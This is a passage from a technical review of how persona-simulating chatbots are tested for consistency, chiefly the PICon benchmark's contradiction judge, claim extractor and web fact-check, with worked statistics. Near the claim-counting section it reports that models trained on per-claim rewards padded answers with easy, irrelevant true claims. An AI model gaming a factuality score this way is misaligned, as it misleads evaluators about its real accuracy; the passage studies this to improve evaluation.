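To test chaining directly, researchers could question the same personas in three separate sessions of equal length, using PICon's chains in one, questions linked only by topic in another, and a fixed list of questions in the third. The same judge would look for contradictions in all three sessions, and people would check its findings. Researchers should report the number of contradictions per substantive answer, since a persona that evades a question has little chance to contradict itself.

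The questions would also have to be equally specific. Otherwise chained questioning might produce more contradictions only because its questions ask for names and streets while those on the fixed list ask for opinions. One solution is to take the questions from one persona's chained session, replace the names with phrases such as "your employer", and put them to a different persona. That persona would have to give as much detail, but the questions would not follow from its own answers. Human participants should also answer every version, because a method that makes truthful people seem inconsistent too is no better at identifying what is wrong with personas.

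Such an experiment would not be expensive. Kim and colleagues report that a PICon session costs between $0.54 and $1.59, or about $1 on average across the eight groups, so two extra sessions for each of their eighty personas would cost around $160, plus the cost of human participants and checking. If chaining made no difference, researchers could replace PICon's forty generated questions with a fixed list, which would cost even less and give every persona the same test.

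## Detecting contradictions in the transcript and on re-asking

Researchers first trained small classifiers to find conflicts in a persona's answers by comparing two sentences at a time. In PICon, a language model reads the transcript and judges each new answer against everything the persona said before it. The model can therefore find conflicts among three or more statements that comparing pairs would miss, but it is much less clear how many it finds.

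### Comparing sentences in pairs

The classifiers perform natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Welleck, Weston and colleagues applied this to chatbots with personas in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). They took sentences from conversations in which people had played invented characters, and annotators reduced the main fact in each sentence to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog). A pair of sentences counts as entailment if their triples match and as a contradiction if the triples clash, as with "short" and "tall" or three sisters and four. This gave 310,110 training pairs, and the best classifier labelled 88% of the test pairs correctly.

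Welleck and colleagues defined contradiction broadly, as two sentences that the same persona is unlikely to say both of. "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor" on this definition, although a few people are both. They left out any relationship that takes more than two sentences to express.

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset built from whole conversations. Crowd workers continued existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. The researchers then compared classifiers that took the entire conversation as input with classifiers that paired the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages and used the highest contradiction score.

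Reading everything at once was slightly more accurate on the crowd workers' conversations (97% against 93%) but much less accurate on conversations between people and chatbots (70% against 85%). When the researchers deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, the classifier that read everything still reported a contradiction about two-thirds of the time, so it had mostly learned what a contradictory last message sounds like. This explains its worse results on the chatbot conversations.

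By design, either at least half of the conversations in each of these tests contained a contradiction or none did. In the original chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictions. The best classifier found 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions, so it raised roughly 900 false alarms. Its accuracy was about 89%, lower than the 95.7% a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

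Comparing pairs also produces more false alarms as a conversation grows, as *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out. A PICon session has 1,225 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one consistent pair in a thousand, independently of the others, would raise at least one false alarm in 71% of sessions with no contradictions.

### Conflicts that no pair contains

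Three of Dana's answers show the other weakness of comparing answers in pairs. She was born in 1984 (A1), started university at eighteen (A3) and graduated in 2001 (A4).

- A1 and A3 fit together, and mean that she started in 2002 or 2003.
- A1 and A4 fit together if she graduated unusually young, at 16 or 17.
- A3 and A4 fit together if she was born in about 1979.

All three cannot be true, because she would have graduated before she started. A classifier that compared every pair correctly would find nothing wrong.

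In tests by Kim and colleagues, one persona stated its spouse's full legal name "as per our marriage certificate". It also said that the person with that name had died on October 26, 2004, and that its marriage certificate was dated June 27, 2018. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together mean that the persona married someone who had been dead for nearly fourteen years.

Logicians call a group of statements a minimal unsatisfiable subset if the statements cannot all be true but removing any one of them resolves the conflict. The group can be of any size. If a persona says that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Ann, the conflict needs all three statements, and a similar loop through ten siblings would need ten. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set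 of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Checking larger groups one by one soon becomes impractical, since fifty answers contain 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four.

Giving a model the whole transcript avoids this search. It can also help with ordinary pairs, whose meaning often depends on the rest of the conversation. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) mentions a chatbot that says in one message that its brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. In isolation, the two claims could refer to different brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one. When Lewis and colleagues added the full dialogue to their checking system's prompts, the share of contradictions it found with GPT-5 rose from 15% to 86%.

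Nobody seems to know how often personas make three or more statements that contradict each other only when taken together, with no two in conflict. Kim and colleagues give an example but no count. Researchers could count these cases by running a pairwise detector and a whole-transcript judge on the same sessions, then having people check the cases that only the judge flagged.

### From verdicts to a score

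PICon's judge labels each answer either "conflict" or "plausible". The non-contradiction rate is

S_nc = 1 − k / (T − f)

where T is the number of answers, f is the position of the first cooperative answer (the first one with any substance), and k is the number of later answers that the judge labels as conflicts. Counting starts after the first cooperative answer because before that there is nothing to contradict.

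Dana gave six answers, and the first was cooperative, so five remain. Only A4 conflicts with what came before, so her rate is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Her refusal to answer the last question (A6) counts as one of the five. Without it, the rate would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so refusing raised the rate. PICon offsets this by combining the rate with cooperativeness in the internal consistency score.

The rate counts conflicting answers, so it can count one mistake several times. If Dana mentioned her 2001 graduation in three more answers, the judge could flag all three. The order of the answers also affects which one is flagged. If she had given her year of birth last, the judge would have flagged that answer instead of the one about her degree. A developer who wants to repair a persona therefore needs to know which statements conflict, and a verdict alone doesn't provide that.

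Locating a conflict is also harder than detecting one. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the pairwise classifier trained on DECODE judged 93% of conversations correctly, but it also identified exactly the right earlier messages in only 81%. Much newer models still have this difficulty. In a study by He and colleagues, models had to find the largest consistent set among about thirty factual claims, a few of which conflicted. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. It kept 97% when a search procedure used the same model to check smaller groups of claims and narrow down each conflict.

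### The rules the judge follows

The judge's prompt contains several rules that protect a persona from unfair verdicts.

- **Charitable reading.** If a statement has one reading that causes a conflict and another that doesn't, the judge must choose the second.
- **Explicit statements come first.** If a persona says it is single, a remark that merely hints at a marriage doesn't count against it.
- **No penalty for ignorance.** Refusing to answer, expressing uncertainty or admitting not to know something is never a conflict.
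- **No second penalty for an old conflict.** The judge flags an answer only if that answer causes, repeats or reinforces a contradiction.

The last rule greatly affects the score. Once Dana has given A4, her statements taken together are inconsistent, and they remain so whatever she says next. A judge that checked the whole transcript for consistency after each answer would fail A4, A5 and A6, reducing her rate from 0.8 to 0.4.

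The instruction to read charitably is harder to apply. No charitable reading reconciles Dana's dates, but the instruction, taken literally, could excuse the persona with the marriage certificate, who might have been widowed in 2004 and married someone else in 2018. That reading is strained, because the persona speaks of one spouse and one certificate, but the prompt sets no limit on how strained a reading can be. The problem is probably worst for conflicts among several statements, because each added statement gives another chance to explain the conflict away.

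*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether models keep to a constraint throughout a long dialogue. Its judge follows the opposite rule and counts ambiguous cases as failures. Either rule is defensible, but scores from a charitable judge and a strict one are not comparable.

### How reliable the judge is

To choose the judge, Kim and colleagues had five annotators label four 50-turn transcripts, 200 turns in all. They ran 13 models on the same turns and used Gwet's AC1 to measure how closely each model agreed with the annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 0.829 against the individual annotators, who averaged 0.885 against each other. On their project page, Kim and colleagues describe this as "near-human-level reliability".

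AC1 measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. With two possible labels, it is

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), with E = 2q(1 − q)

where A is the share of items on which the raters agree, and q is the share of items labelled as conflicts, averaged over the two raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 because it stays stable when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar statistic, can be low in that situation even when the raters rarely disagree.

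The same stability hides missed contradictions. Suppose 12 of 200 turns contain a conflict and an annotator labels every turn correctly. The table compares three imaginary judges with that annotator.

| Judge | Conflicts found | False alarms | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Finds half | 6 of 12 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Finds all | 12 of 12 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

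Each judge disagrees with the annotator on 12 turns, so AC1 hardly distinguishes them, although one is useless and another misses nothing.

Gemini's AC1 of 0.829 is lower than any of these values. If 5% to 10% of the turns contained a conflict, that score would mean disagreement on about 30 of the 200 turns, compared with about 20 between two annotators, and a judge that flagged nothing would have scored higher. These estimates assume that the 0.829 covers contradictions alone, which is uncertain because Gemini also judges fact-checks and repeated answers, and Kim and colleagues report only one AC1 for it.

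The annotators may also have missed contradictions. People easily overlook conflicts among three statements scattered over fifty turns, and a model that correctly flagged these would have a lower agreement score. GPT-5's AC1 was only 0.732 in this comparison, which doesn't show whether it flagged more false contradictions than Gemini or found more real ones.

Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real contradictions found) would be better evidence. Lewis and colleagues measured both for several models on 500 conversations, half of which ended with a message that contradicted an earlier one. The table shows the results when each model simply acted as a judge.

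| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 94.4% |

GPT-4o missed more than a third of the contradictions and DeepSeek-V3 nearly half. Lewis and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may well do better. But their task was easier than PICon's in one respect, because each contradiction involved a single earlier message.

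False alarms matter as much as misses when real contradictions are rare. GPT-5's figures imply that it wrongly flagged 8% of the consistent conversations. At that rate, a person who never contradicted themselves in a PICon session would still have about four of 49 answers flagged, for a non-contradiction rate of 0.92, slightly below the human participants' average of 0.94. PICon's judge probably raises fewer false alarms, since it interprets answers charitably and some persona groups averaged 0.97 or 0.98, although those groups also evaded many questions. Even so, some of the roughly three contradictions it flagged per human session could be mistakes. The annotators could not have caught them, because Kim and colleagues withheld the human transcripts to protect the participants' privacy.

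One remedy is to test the judge on errors that researchers have planted. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for chatbots with long memories, similarly gives each judge a set of plausible but wrong answers, requires it to reject at least 95% of them, and publishes the rejection rate next to the results. For PICon, researchers could insert known contradictions into consistent transcripts, including some that span three or four answers, and count how many the judge finds. They would need to place the conflicting answers far apart. In *TWIST*, models given only the relevant parts of a conversation found every contradiction, but this is little evidence of how they would do with the full record.

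### Asking the same question again

For the opening questions that PICon repeats, the retest consistency score is

RC = (repeated questions with matching answers) / m

where m is the number of repeated questions, here ten. The judge sees one question and its two answers, and decides whether the answers are "essentially the same in meaning". If Dana gave matching answers to nine of the ten questions but changed her year of birth, her score would be 0.9.

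This judge has none of the rules that make the contradiction judge lenient. It marked some human participants as inconsistent because they replied to a repeated question with "I already answered that", which Kim and colleagues give as the reason people averaged 0.94 and not 1. The reply contradicts nothing and is a natural reaction to hearing the same question twice. Under the same prompt, a persona that said "I'd rather not say" both times would presumably pass. It would be fairer to treat both kinds of reply as missing answers and leave them out of the score.

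*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) scores answers to repeated questions without a judge. It asks a simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation starts and again as it goes on. Software converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original. This gradual scale suits moods and worries better than facts, because "I was born in 1984" and "I was born in 1948" are nearly identical sentences and would probably have similar embeddings.

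### Asking in a fresh conversation

A persona can copy its earlier answers within a session, so Kim and colleagues also asked each persona the ten questions in a new session, without access to the old one. The persona can then match an earlier answer only if its profile or training determines that answer, or if the model happens to invent the same detail twice.

They did this under two conditions. In the default one, the questions came in the same order and the model chose its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. In the other, they shuffled the questions and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. The table compares both with retest consistency within a session. Descriptive Persona is a set of detailed written profiles from a 2025 study by Ang Li and colleagues.

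| Persona group | Same session | New session, default | New session, greedy and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 | not tested |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the three groups with low retest scores were inherently unstable or became unstable as the conversation grew. Both seem to be true, since all three changed many answers even in a new session and did worse within a long one, especially OpenCharacter. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM often gave irrelevant replies, so some of their mismatches may be failures to answer rather than changes of identity.

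The old answers helped in the first three groups. DeepPersona's answers matched on 89% of the questions within a session but only 65% in a new one, which suggests that its profiles leave some of these facts open and the model fills them in differently each time. This matters in a study that returns to the same personas, or runs them in separate experiments and treats the results as coming from the same people, though it may not matter to a researcher who interviews each persona once.

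The effect of greedy decoding is hard to interpret because the order of the questions changed at the same time. Scores rose in four groups and fell in two. On the project page, Kim and colleagues take this to mean that random word choice is a primary source of instability. In the paper, they conclude nearly the opposite, that the order of the questions can destabilize answers even without randomness. The paper's conclusion is better supported, because greedy decoding should give almost identical answers to identical input, so most of the remaining mismatches must come from the new order. How much randomness adds is unclear, since each group had only ten personas and scores varied widely within some groups. Researchers could find out by testing shuffled questions with normal random word choice, which the study did not do, and comparing the results with the greedy condition.

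Kim and colleagues report no new-session scores for people. People would presumably give the same year of birth but might well answer differently about their main activity or whether their family saved money last year. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.87 is poor or normal.

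## Turning answers into checkable claims

A judge can look for contradictions in a persona's answers as they stand, but a fact-checking system first breaks each answer into claims and checks them separately. In A4, for example, Dana says, "I graduated from the University of Pittsburgh in 2001 with a degree in Chemical Pedagogy." The university is real, the degree looks doubtful, and nobody can look up Dana's graduation because she is invented. A single verdict on the sentence would hide which part failed, and a web search for all of it at once would probably find little. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the same reason for splitting news sentences, such as one that reports both a stimulus package and a fall in unemployment.

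Two early systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), split model-written text into short statements. FActScore cut biographies into statements with one piece of information each, and SAFE added steps to clarify vague references and drop irrelevant statements. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that FActScore left pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." They also found that SAFE produced statements nobody could check, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and trivial ones, such as "Longwood House is a place." Their own system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a search could confirm or refute. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of judgments.

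VeriScore is designed to skip fiction. It extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from creative stories. A persona's answers are largely fiction too, so an extractor for persona agents has to pick out the parts that refer to the real world.

### Three demands on a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) set out three requirements for extracted claims in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They also built a claim extractor called Claimify at Microsoft Research.

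A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. A4 entails that the University of Pittsburgh offered a degree in Chemical Pedagogy in 2001, but not that it still does, because the university could have dropped the degree since.

Completeness means that the claims capture everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson call this "coverage", but in PICon that word means the share of turns with at least one searchable claim. A complete extractor takes both numbers from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and leaves out "iconic".

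A decontextualized claim can be understood without the surrounding text and keeps its original meaning. Decontextualizing claims from conversations is difficult because answers depend on earlier ones. *WildClaims* (2025), which extracts claims from chatbot conversations, gives the example "It was released in 2010", where "it" is the first iPad.

People disagree about how much context a claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson measure whether missing context affects the fact-check. They write a second version of the claim with all the context, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. In one example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find evidence that Smith opposes regulating something else and reject the claim, although the original sentence is true.

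Dana's A5 has the opposite problem. "Marlow's Diner exists" is easy to understand, but a Marlow's Diner in any city would support it. If the claim placed the diner near Dana's home, the verdict could change.

Metropolitansky and Larson do not require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting them. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can sensibly be split into two claims, one for each state, but one could also extract "California exists". They also note that splitting claims more finely did not consistently improve fact-checking in earlier studies.

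However, an extractor that returned a clear, fully checkable sentence unchanged would then meet all three demands. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, adds a measure that such an extractor would fail. It groups claims that overlap in meaning and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. One undivided sentence scores 0, and so do four paraphrases of the same claim, while four distinct claims score log 4, or about 1.39.

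### How well extractors meet the demands

Claimify works in four stages. It splits the text into sentences and attaches the surrounding context to each, removes anything that can't be checked, resolves ambiguous wording, and divides what remains into claims. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, using GPT-4o for all four. In the table, "checkable content captured" is recall, and F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision falls when an extractor includes uncheckable content. The last column gives the share of claims that either lacked no context or whose missing context did no harm when the evidence came from Google.

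| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable content captured | Completeness (F1) | Enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 86.3% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 71.5% | 78.3% |

The best extractors rarely misstate the text, but they omit information, and all four often drop context that matters. For 11.5% of Claimify's claims, adding the missing context changed the verdict. For another 7.9%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the full one. This can happen when a search finds a different person with the same name.

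Later studies found much the same pattern. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated its source and 13 were unclear out of context. *Peerify* (2026) tested three extractors on scientific peer reviews and found precision of 0.87 to 0.89 but recall of only 0.54 to 0.76. None of these studies used persona agents, whose answers are shorter and more conversational, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

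### How PICon extracts claims

After each answer, PICon gives its extractor, GPT-5.1, a long prompt with the question, the answer and a list of everything the extractor has already extracted from the conversation.

It first looks for named things. The prompt lists fifteen types, including people, organizations, places, buildings, products, events, laws and languages. The name has to appear in the answer itself, relate to the interviewee and be verifiable through a public web search. Common nouns don't count, and neither do dates or quantities by themselves.

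For each new name in an answer, the model writes one claim that the named entity exists, such as "The company 'X' is a real organization." It then adds a claim for any other checkable fact the answer states about that entity, such as Kim and colleagues' example, "Chase Center is located in San Francisco."

Finally, the model removes anything already on the list, including paraphrases, and leaves out doubtful cases. This keeps a persona from getting credit for the same fact more than once, but it also lowers coverage. The stated goal in the prompt is "precision over time" rather than recall.

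Codes and e-mail addresses have special rules, presumably because a search can rarely confirm a specific one. If Dana gave the number of her teaching certificate, the claim would be that such certificates exist or that the number has a plausible format. For a university e-mail address, the claim is only that the university uses the domain in the address. The model ignores addresses from well-known personal e-mail providers.

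Applied to Dana's six answers, the rules produce four claims.

| Answer | Extracted claims | What the extractor leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (born in 1984) | None | A year by itself |
| A2 (teaches in Pittsburgh) | Pittsburgh is a real location. | Her job, and a school without a name |
| A3 (started university at eighteen) | None | An age, and a university without a name |
| A4 (her degree) | The University of Pittsburgh is a real organization. The University of Pittsburgh offers a degree in Chemical Pedagogy. | Her graduation and its year |
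| A5 (Marlow's Diner) | The entity "Marlow's Diner" exists. | Her Saturday habit, and "round the corner" |
| A6 (declines to answer) | None | Nothing |

The claim about the degree is probably the most useful of the four, but the rules barely allow it. Claims are supposed to be facts that the answer states explicitly, and Dana only implies that the university offers this degree. A model that applied the rule literally would stop at the claim that the university exists, and A4 would pass the fact-check. Kim and colleagues' example of external inconsistency, a student whose major does not exist at their university, depends on the same inference. The claim should also keep the year, because otherwise a degree that the university has since discontinued could count as an error.

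### Claims that can hardly fail

Song and colleagues' annotators dismissed claims like "Pittsburgh is a real location" as trivial. Existence claims are useful in a persona test because a model may invent a school or a diner. But no persona will fail a check on whether Pittsburgh exists, and few will fail one on a person's name. PICon's questioner asks for the names of managers, supervisors and pastors, and "The person 'John Miller' is a real individual" is true because somebody has that name, whether or not the persona's John Miller exists.

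These easy claims can dilute real errors. The prompt treats "Boston, Massachusetts, USA" as three places, each with its own existence claim. Suppose a persona names a school that does not exist. If that is the only claim in the answer and the evidence refutes it, the answer's non-refutation rate is 0. If the persona makes the same mistake but also mentions the city, state and country for the first time, the rate rises to 0.75, leaving aside any claim about where the school is.

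Huang points out that two systems will give a text different factuality scores if they split it into different numbers of claims. Claim counts can differ a lot. In Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test, DnD had about 27,700 claims and VeriScore about 7,400 from the same set of answers.

A model can also learn to raise its score by making easy claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined a training method that rewarded a model for every supported claim, relevant or not. Claims irrelevant to the request appeared in 36% of the biographies the trained model wrote. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that gave long answers. PICon is less vulnerable to this because it counts each fact once and requires names to relate to the interviewee.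 Still, training a persona on PICon scores might produce one that recites real place names.

### What the extractor leaves out

PICon never checks whether Dana graduated in 2001, because that is a speaker-centric claim. A search would find nothing or someone else with her name.

A search could check claims about the lives of imitated public figures, but Kim and colleagues exclude these claims too, for a different reason. The fact-check covers whether the things a persona mentions match the real world, and they treat the accuracy of its life story as a separate matter. Applying the same rule to every persona also keeps the comparison fair, because only the imitated public figures could fail a check of their life stories.

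The drawback is that the external consistency score covers only what a persona says about the world, not its biography. This matters most for the Character.ai group. Kim and colleagues chose public figures for it because Wikipedia documents their demographic details, so they could have checked at least the basic facts. A separate biography score for these personas would expose errors about their lives without affecting the comparison with the other groups.

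PICon's contradiction judge should still catch some biographical errors that the fact-check doesn't cover, such as the conflict between Dana's year of birth and her graduation.

No part of PICon compares false statements with outside evidence if they contain no names. If Dana, a chemistry teacher, said that table salt is an acid, Claimify would presumably extract the claim, but PICon's extractor would have no name to attach it to. A simulated patient's wrong statement about how an illness develops could mislead a student more than a wrong street name would.

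### How accurate the extractor is

To choose a model for the extractor, Kim and colleagues had five annotators extract names and claims by hand from the four transcripts also used to choose the judge, with differences settled by majority vote or discussion. Kim and colleagues then ran 13 models on the same transcripts. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 for extracting names, 0.77. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.73, so about a fifth of the names it extracted were not on the annotators' list, and it missed 27% of the names that were.

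Extraction quality depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.91 but found only 51% of the names, while GPT-5, PICon's questioner, had a precision of 0.52. Kim and colleagues chose the model by F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. That is a little odd for an extractor whose prompt prioritizes precision, although Claude would have missed nearly half of the names.

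After choosing GPT-5.1, the researchers ran it on full sessions and had annotators correct its lists of claims by deleting wrong ones and adding missing ones. Against the corrected lists, its micro F1, which pools all the claims, was 0.903. Its macro F1, which averages separate scores so that parts with few claims count as much as parts with many, was 0.887.

The 0.903 and the 0.77 measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that the extractor is better than the lower one indicates. Annotators listed names from scratch for the 0.77, but for the 0.903 they started from the claims in the model's own output. Reviewers can easily overlook claims that are missing from a list, and they may accept borderline ones they would not have written themselves, so the 0.903 is probably somewhat inflated.

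Counting errors makes the difference clearer. A precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.73 mean that for every 100 names the model got right, it added about 23 wrong ones and missed about 37. If the claim score treats deletions as false alarms and additions as misses, an F1 of 0.903 means about 21 corrections for every 100 claims the annotators kept.

### What a missed name does to the scores

PICon never searches for a name that the extractor misses. If the answer contains no other name, the turn counts as having nothing to check, and coverage falls.

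Suppose a persona gives one new, checkable name in 30 of its 50 answers, so its coverage should be 0.60. With a recall of 0.73, the extractor would find about 22 of the names, and measured coverage would be 0.44. If each of the 30 answers contained three names, and the misses were independent, the extractor would miss all three only 2% of the time, and measured coverage would be about 0.59. Missed names therefore lower measured coverage less for personas that give several names per answer. The real loss may be smaller, because a missed name does not go on the list of things already extracted, so the extractor can still find it when the persona mentions it again. Wrongly extracted names raise measured coverage.

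The effect on the non-refutation rate depends on which names the extractor misses. If it misses real and invented names equally often, the rate becomes less precise but not systematically wrong. If it recognizes real names, such as the University of Pittsburgh, more reliably than invented ones, such as Marlow's Diner, invented names will go unchecked more often and personas will look more accurate than they are. Kim and colleagues do not break down the errors by type of name.

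The extractor's accuracy on human answers is also unknown, because the annotators saw only persona transcripts. Many human participants were Korean and typed in English, so they may have mentioned local schools and shops that GPT-5.1 was less likely to recognize. Missing those names would lower the human coverage score, and with it the standard that personas have to meet. Researchers could measure the extractor's accuracy without showing the transcripts to anyone else by asking each participant to check the names extracted from their own session.

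## Checking claims against web evidence

After PICon extracts a claim, it searches the web, questions the persona and judges the claim. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a simulated professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says that it taught CS 161 last semester. From this, the extractor derives the claim that the university offers CS 161. The questioning model searches for the course, finds one on computer security, and asks the professor whether this is the course it meant, and the professor says yes. After the session, the judge compares the claim with the evidence.

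The judge gives each claim one of three verdicts. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence clearly confirms the claim, "refuted" if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and "not enough information" otherwise. This last category includes cases where the search found a different thing with the same name, or found the right thing but nothing about the specific claim.

Dana's four claims might fare as follows, assuming that she confirms each search result.

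| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh is a real location. | The city's website | Supported |
| The University of Pittsburgh is a real organization. | The university's website | Supported |
| The University of Pittsburgh offers a degree in Chemical Pedagogy. | A full list of degrees that lacks this one | Refuted |
| The entity "Marlow's Diner" exists. | Nothing relevant | Not enough information |

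Only the claim about her degree counts against her. Kim and colleagues write that they exclude claims without enough information from the non-refutation rate, but their formula divides the number of refuted claims by the number of all confirmed claims. Under that formula, an answer whose only claim is about the diner gets a perfect rate, the same as if the search had found the diner on a map.

### The confirmation question

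When a name is common, such as John Miller or Central High School, the search may find the wrong person or place. The judge may then refute a true statement or support a false one. The human participants, who knew what they had meant, rejected 18% of their claims at this step, presumably in most cases because the search had found something else.

An invented persona has no such knowledge. If Dana says her head of department is John Miller, her profile doesn't specify which John Miller, so her answer to the confirmation question decides it. She can therefore accept any match the search finds, even a Marlow's Diner in Ohio.

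She can also say no, and PICon then drops the claim. The denial doesn't lower her score elsewhere, because the contradiction judge never treats it as a conflict and the answer still counts towards coverage, which requires only that PICon searched for a claim.

The table shows how many claims each group disowned. The last column gives the possible range of the non-refutation rate if PICon had kept those claims. If a group disowned a share d of its claims and the non-refutation rate among the rest was p, the range runs from (1 − d)p, if the evidence refuted every disowned claim, to (1 − d)p + d, if it refuted none. The ranges are approximate because the published figures are averages over answers and personas.

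| Group | Claims disowned | Non-refutation rate | Possible range with all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 18% | 0.95 | 0.78–0.96 |
| DeepPersona | 7% | 0.98 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Character.ai | 10% | 0.79 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Human Simulacra | 33% | 0.89 | 0.60–0.93 |
| Consistent LLM | 69% | 1.00 | 0.31–1.00 |
| OpenCharacter | 77% | 0.70 | 0.16–0.93 |

The non-refutation rate is not very informative for the last two groups. OpenCharacter gave searchable claims in only 9% of its answers, or four or five per session, and then retracted about three-quarters of them, which probably leaves one or two claims per persona. Consistent LLM's perfect score is based on only a handful of claims.

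Both models often gave irrelevant replies, so many of their rejections may simply be failures to say yes. It is unlikely that the models were avoiding the check on purpose. A low rejection rate is not necessarily a good sign. DeepPersona rejected 7% of its claims, a smaller share than people did, possibly because it accepted some search results that a real person would have corrected.

It would be better to follow a denial with another question. A person who says "no, not that one" can usually say which one they meant, and PICon could then search again. If the persona can't, PICon could count the claim as unverified instead of dropping it. The questioner could also occasionally offer a plainly wrong result, such as a diner in another state, to test whether the persona accepts anything it is shown.

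### Not refuted, but not shown to be true either

Web evidence may fail to contradict a claim because the claim is true or because nobody has published anything about it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) gives an extreme example. Heather Renze, who had worked at the software company Evernote, used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 short entries about her life, one for each day of the year. The documented prompt contained a template, two sample entries and a quotation for the day, but not her two memoirs, her talks or her other writing. Another model later compared the main scene in each entry with those works.

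| Verdict on the scene | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Archive confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the archive to anchor it | 108 | 29.5% |
| Archive contradicts the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

The book scores 94.8% on not being refuted, about the same as human participants in PICon, but 96.7% of its entries fail if they need positive support. The recurring falsehoods included children Renze doesn't have and an ocean crossing she never made, but most of the invented scenes were too ordinary for any record to contradict.

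The audit covers one person's life, and that person is also its author. A model assigned the labels, and Renze ruled on only four points. One of those rulings cleared true statements about her education that the audit had flagged as errors. Two other models each re-rated 60 entries, and they agreed with the original labels 95% and 98% of the time on whether a scene was confirmed. Their labels matched the original less well on contradictions, and one model found six in its sample where the original audit had found two. The 5.2% figure for contradictions is therefore much less certain than the 96.7% figure for confirmed scenes.

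The scenes are also speaker-centric claims, which PICon doesn't check. It is far easier to find evidence that a university exists than that somebody had a particular conversation in 2009, so the gap in PICon must be smaller. Kim and colleagues do not report what share of claims the evidence supported, so we don't know how much smaller.

Renze repeated the exercise with newer models. Given the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote entries for 60 of the days, and the raters could confirm none of the 120 scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the archive, the raters confirmed 10 of 60 scenes.

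These raters found no contradictions, even in 60 entries from the original book, and this result matters more for persona tests. They worked from excerpts that a search had retrieved for each entry, while the original audit used the whole archive and found contradictions in one of every twenty entries. The raters differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having less evidence. But less evidence gives a checker fewer chances to find a conflict, so a test that penalizes only refuted claims will give a persona a better score when the search is worse.

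### When finding nothing should count

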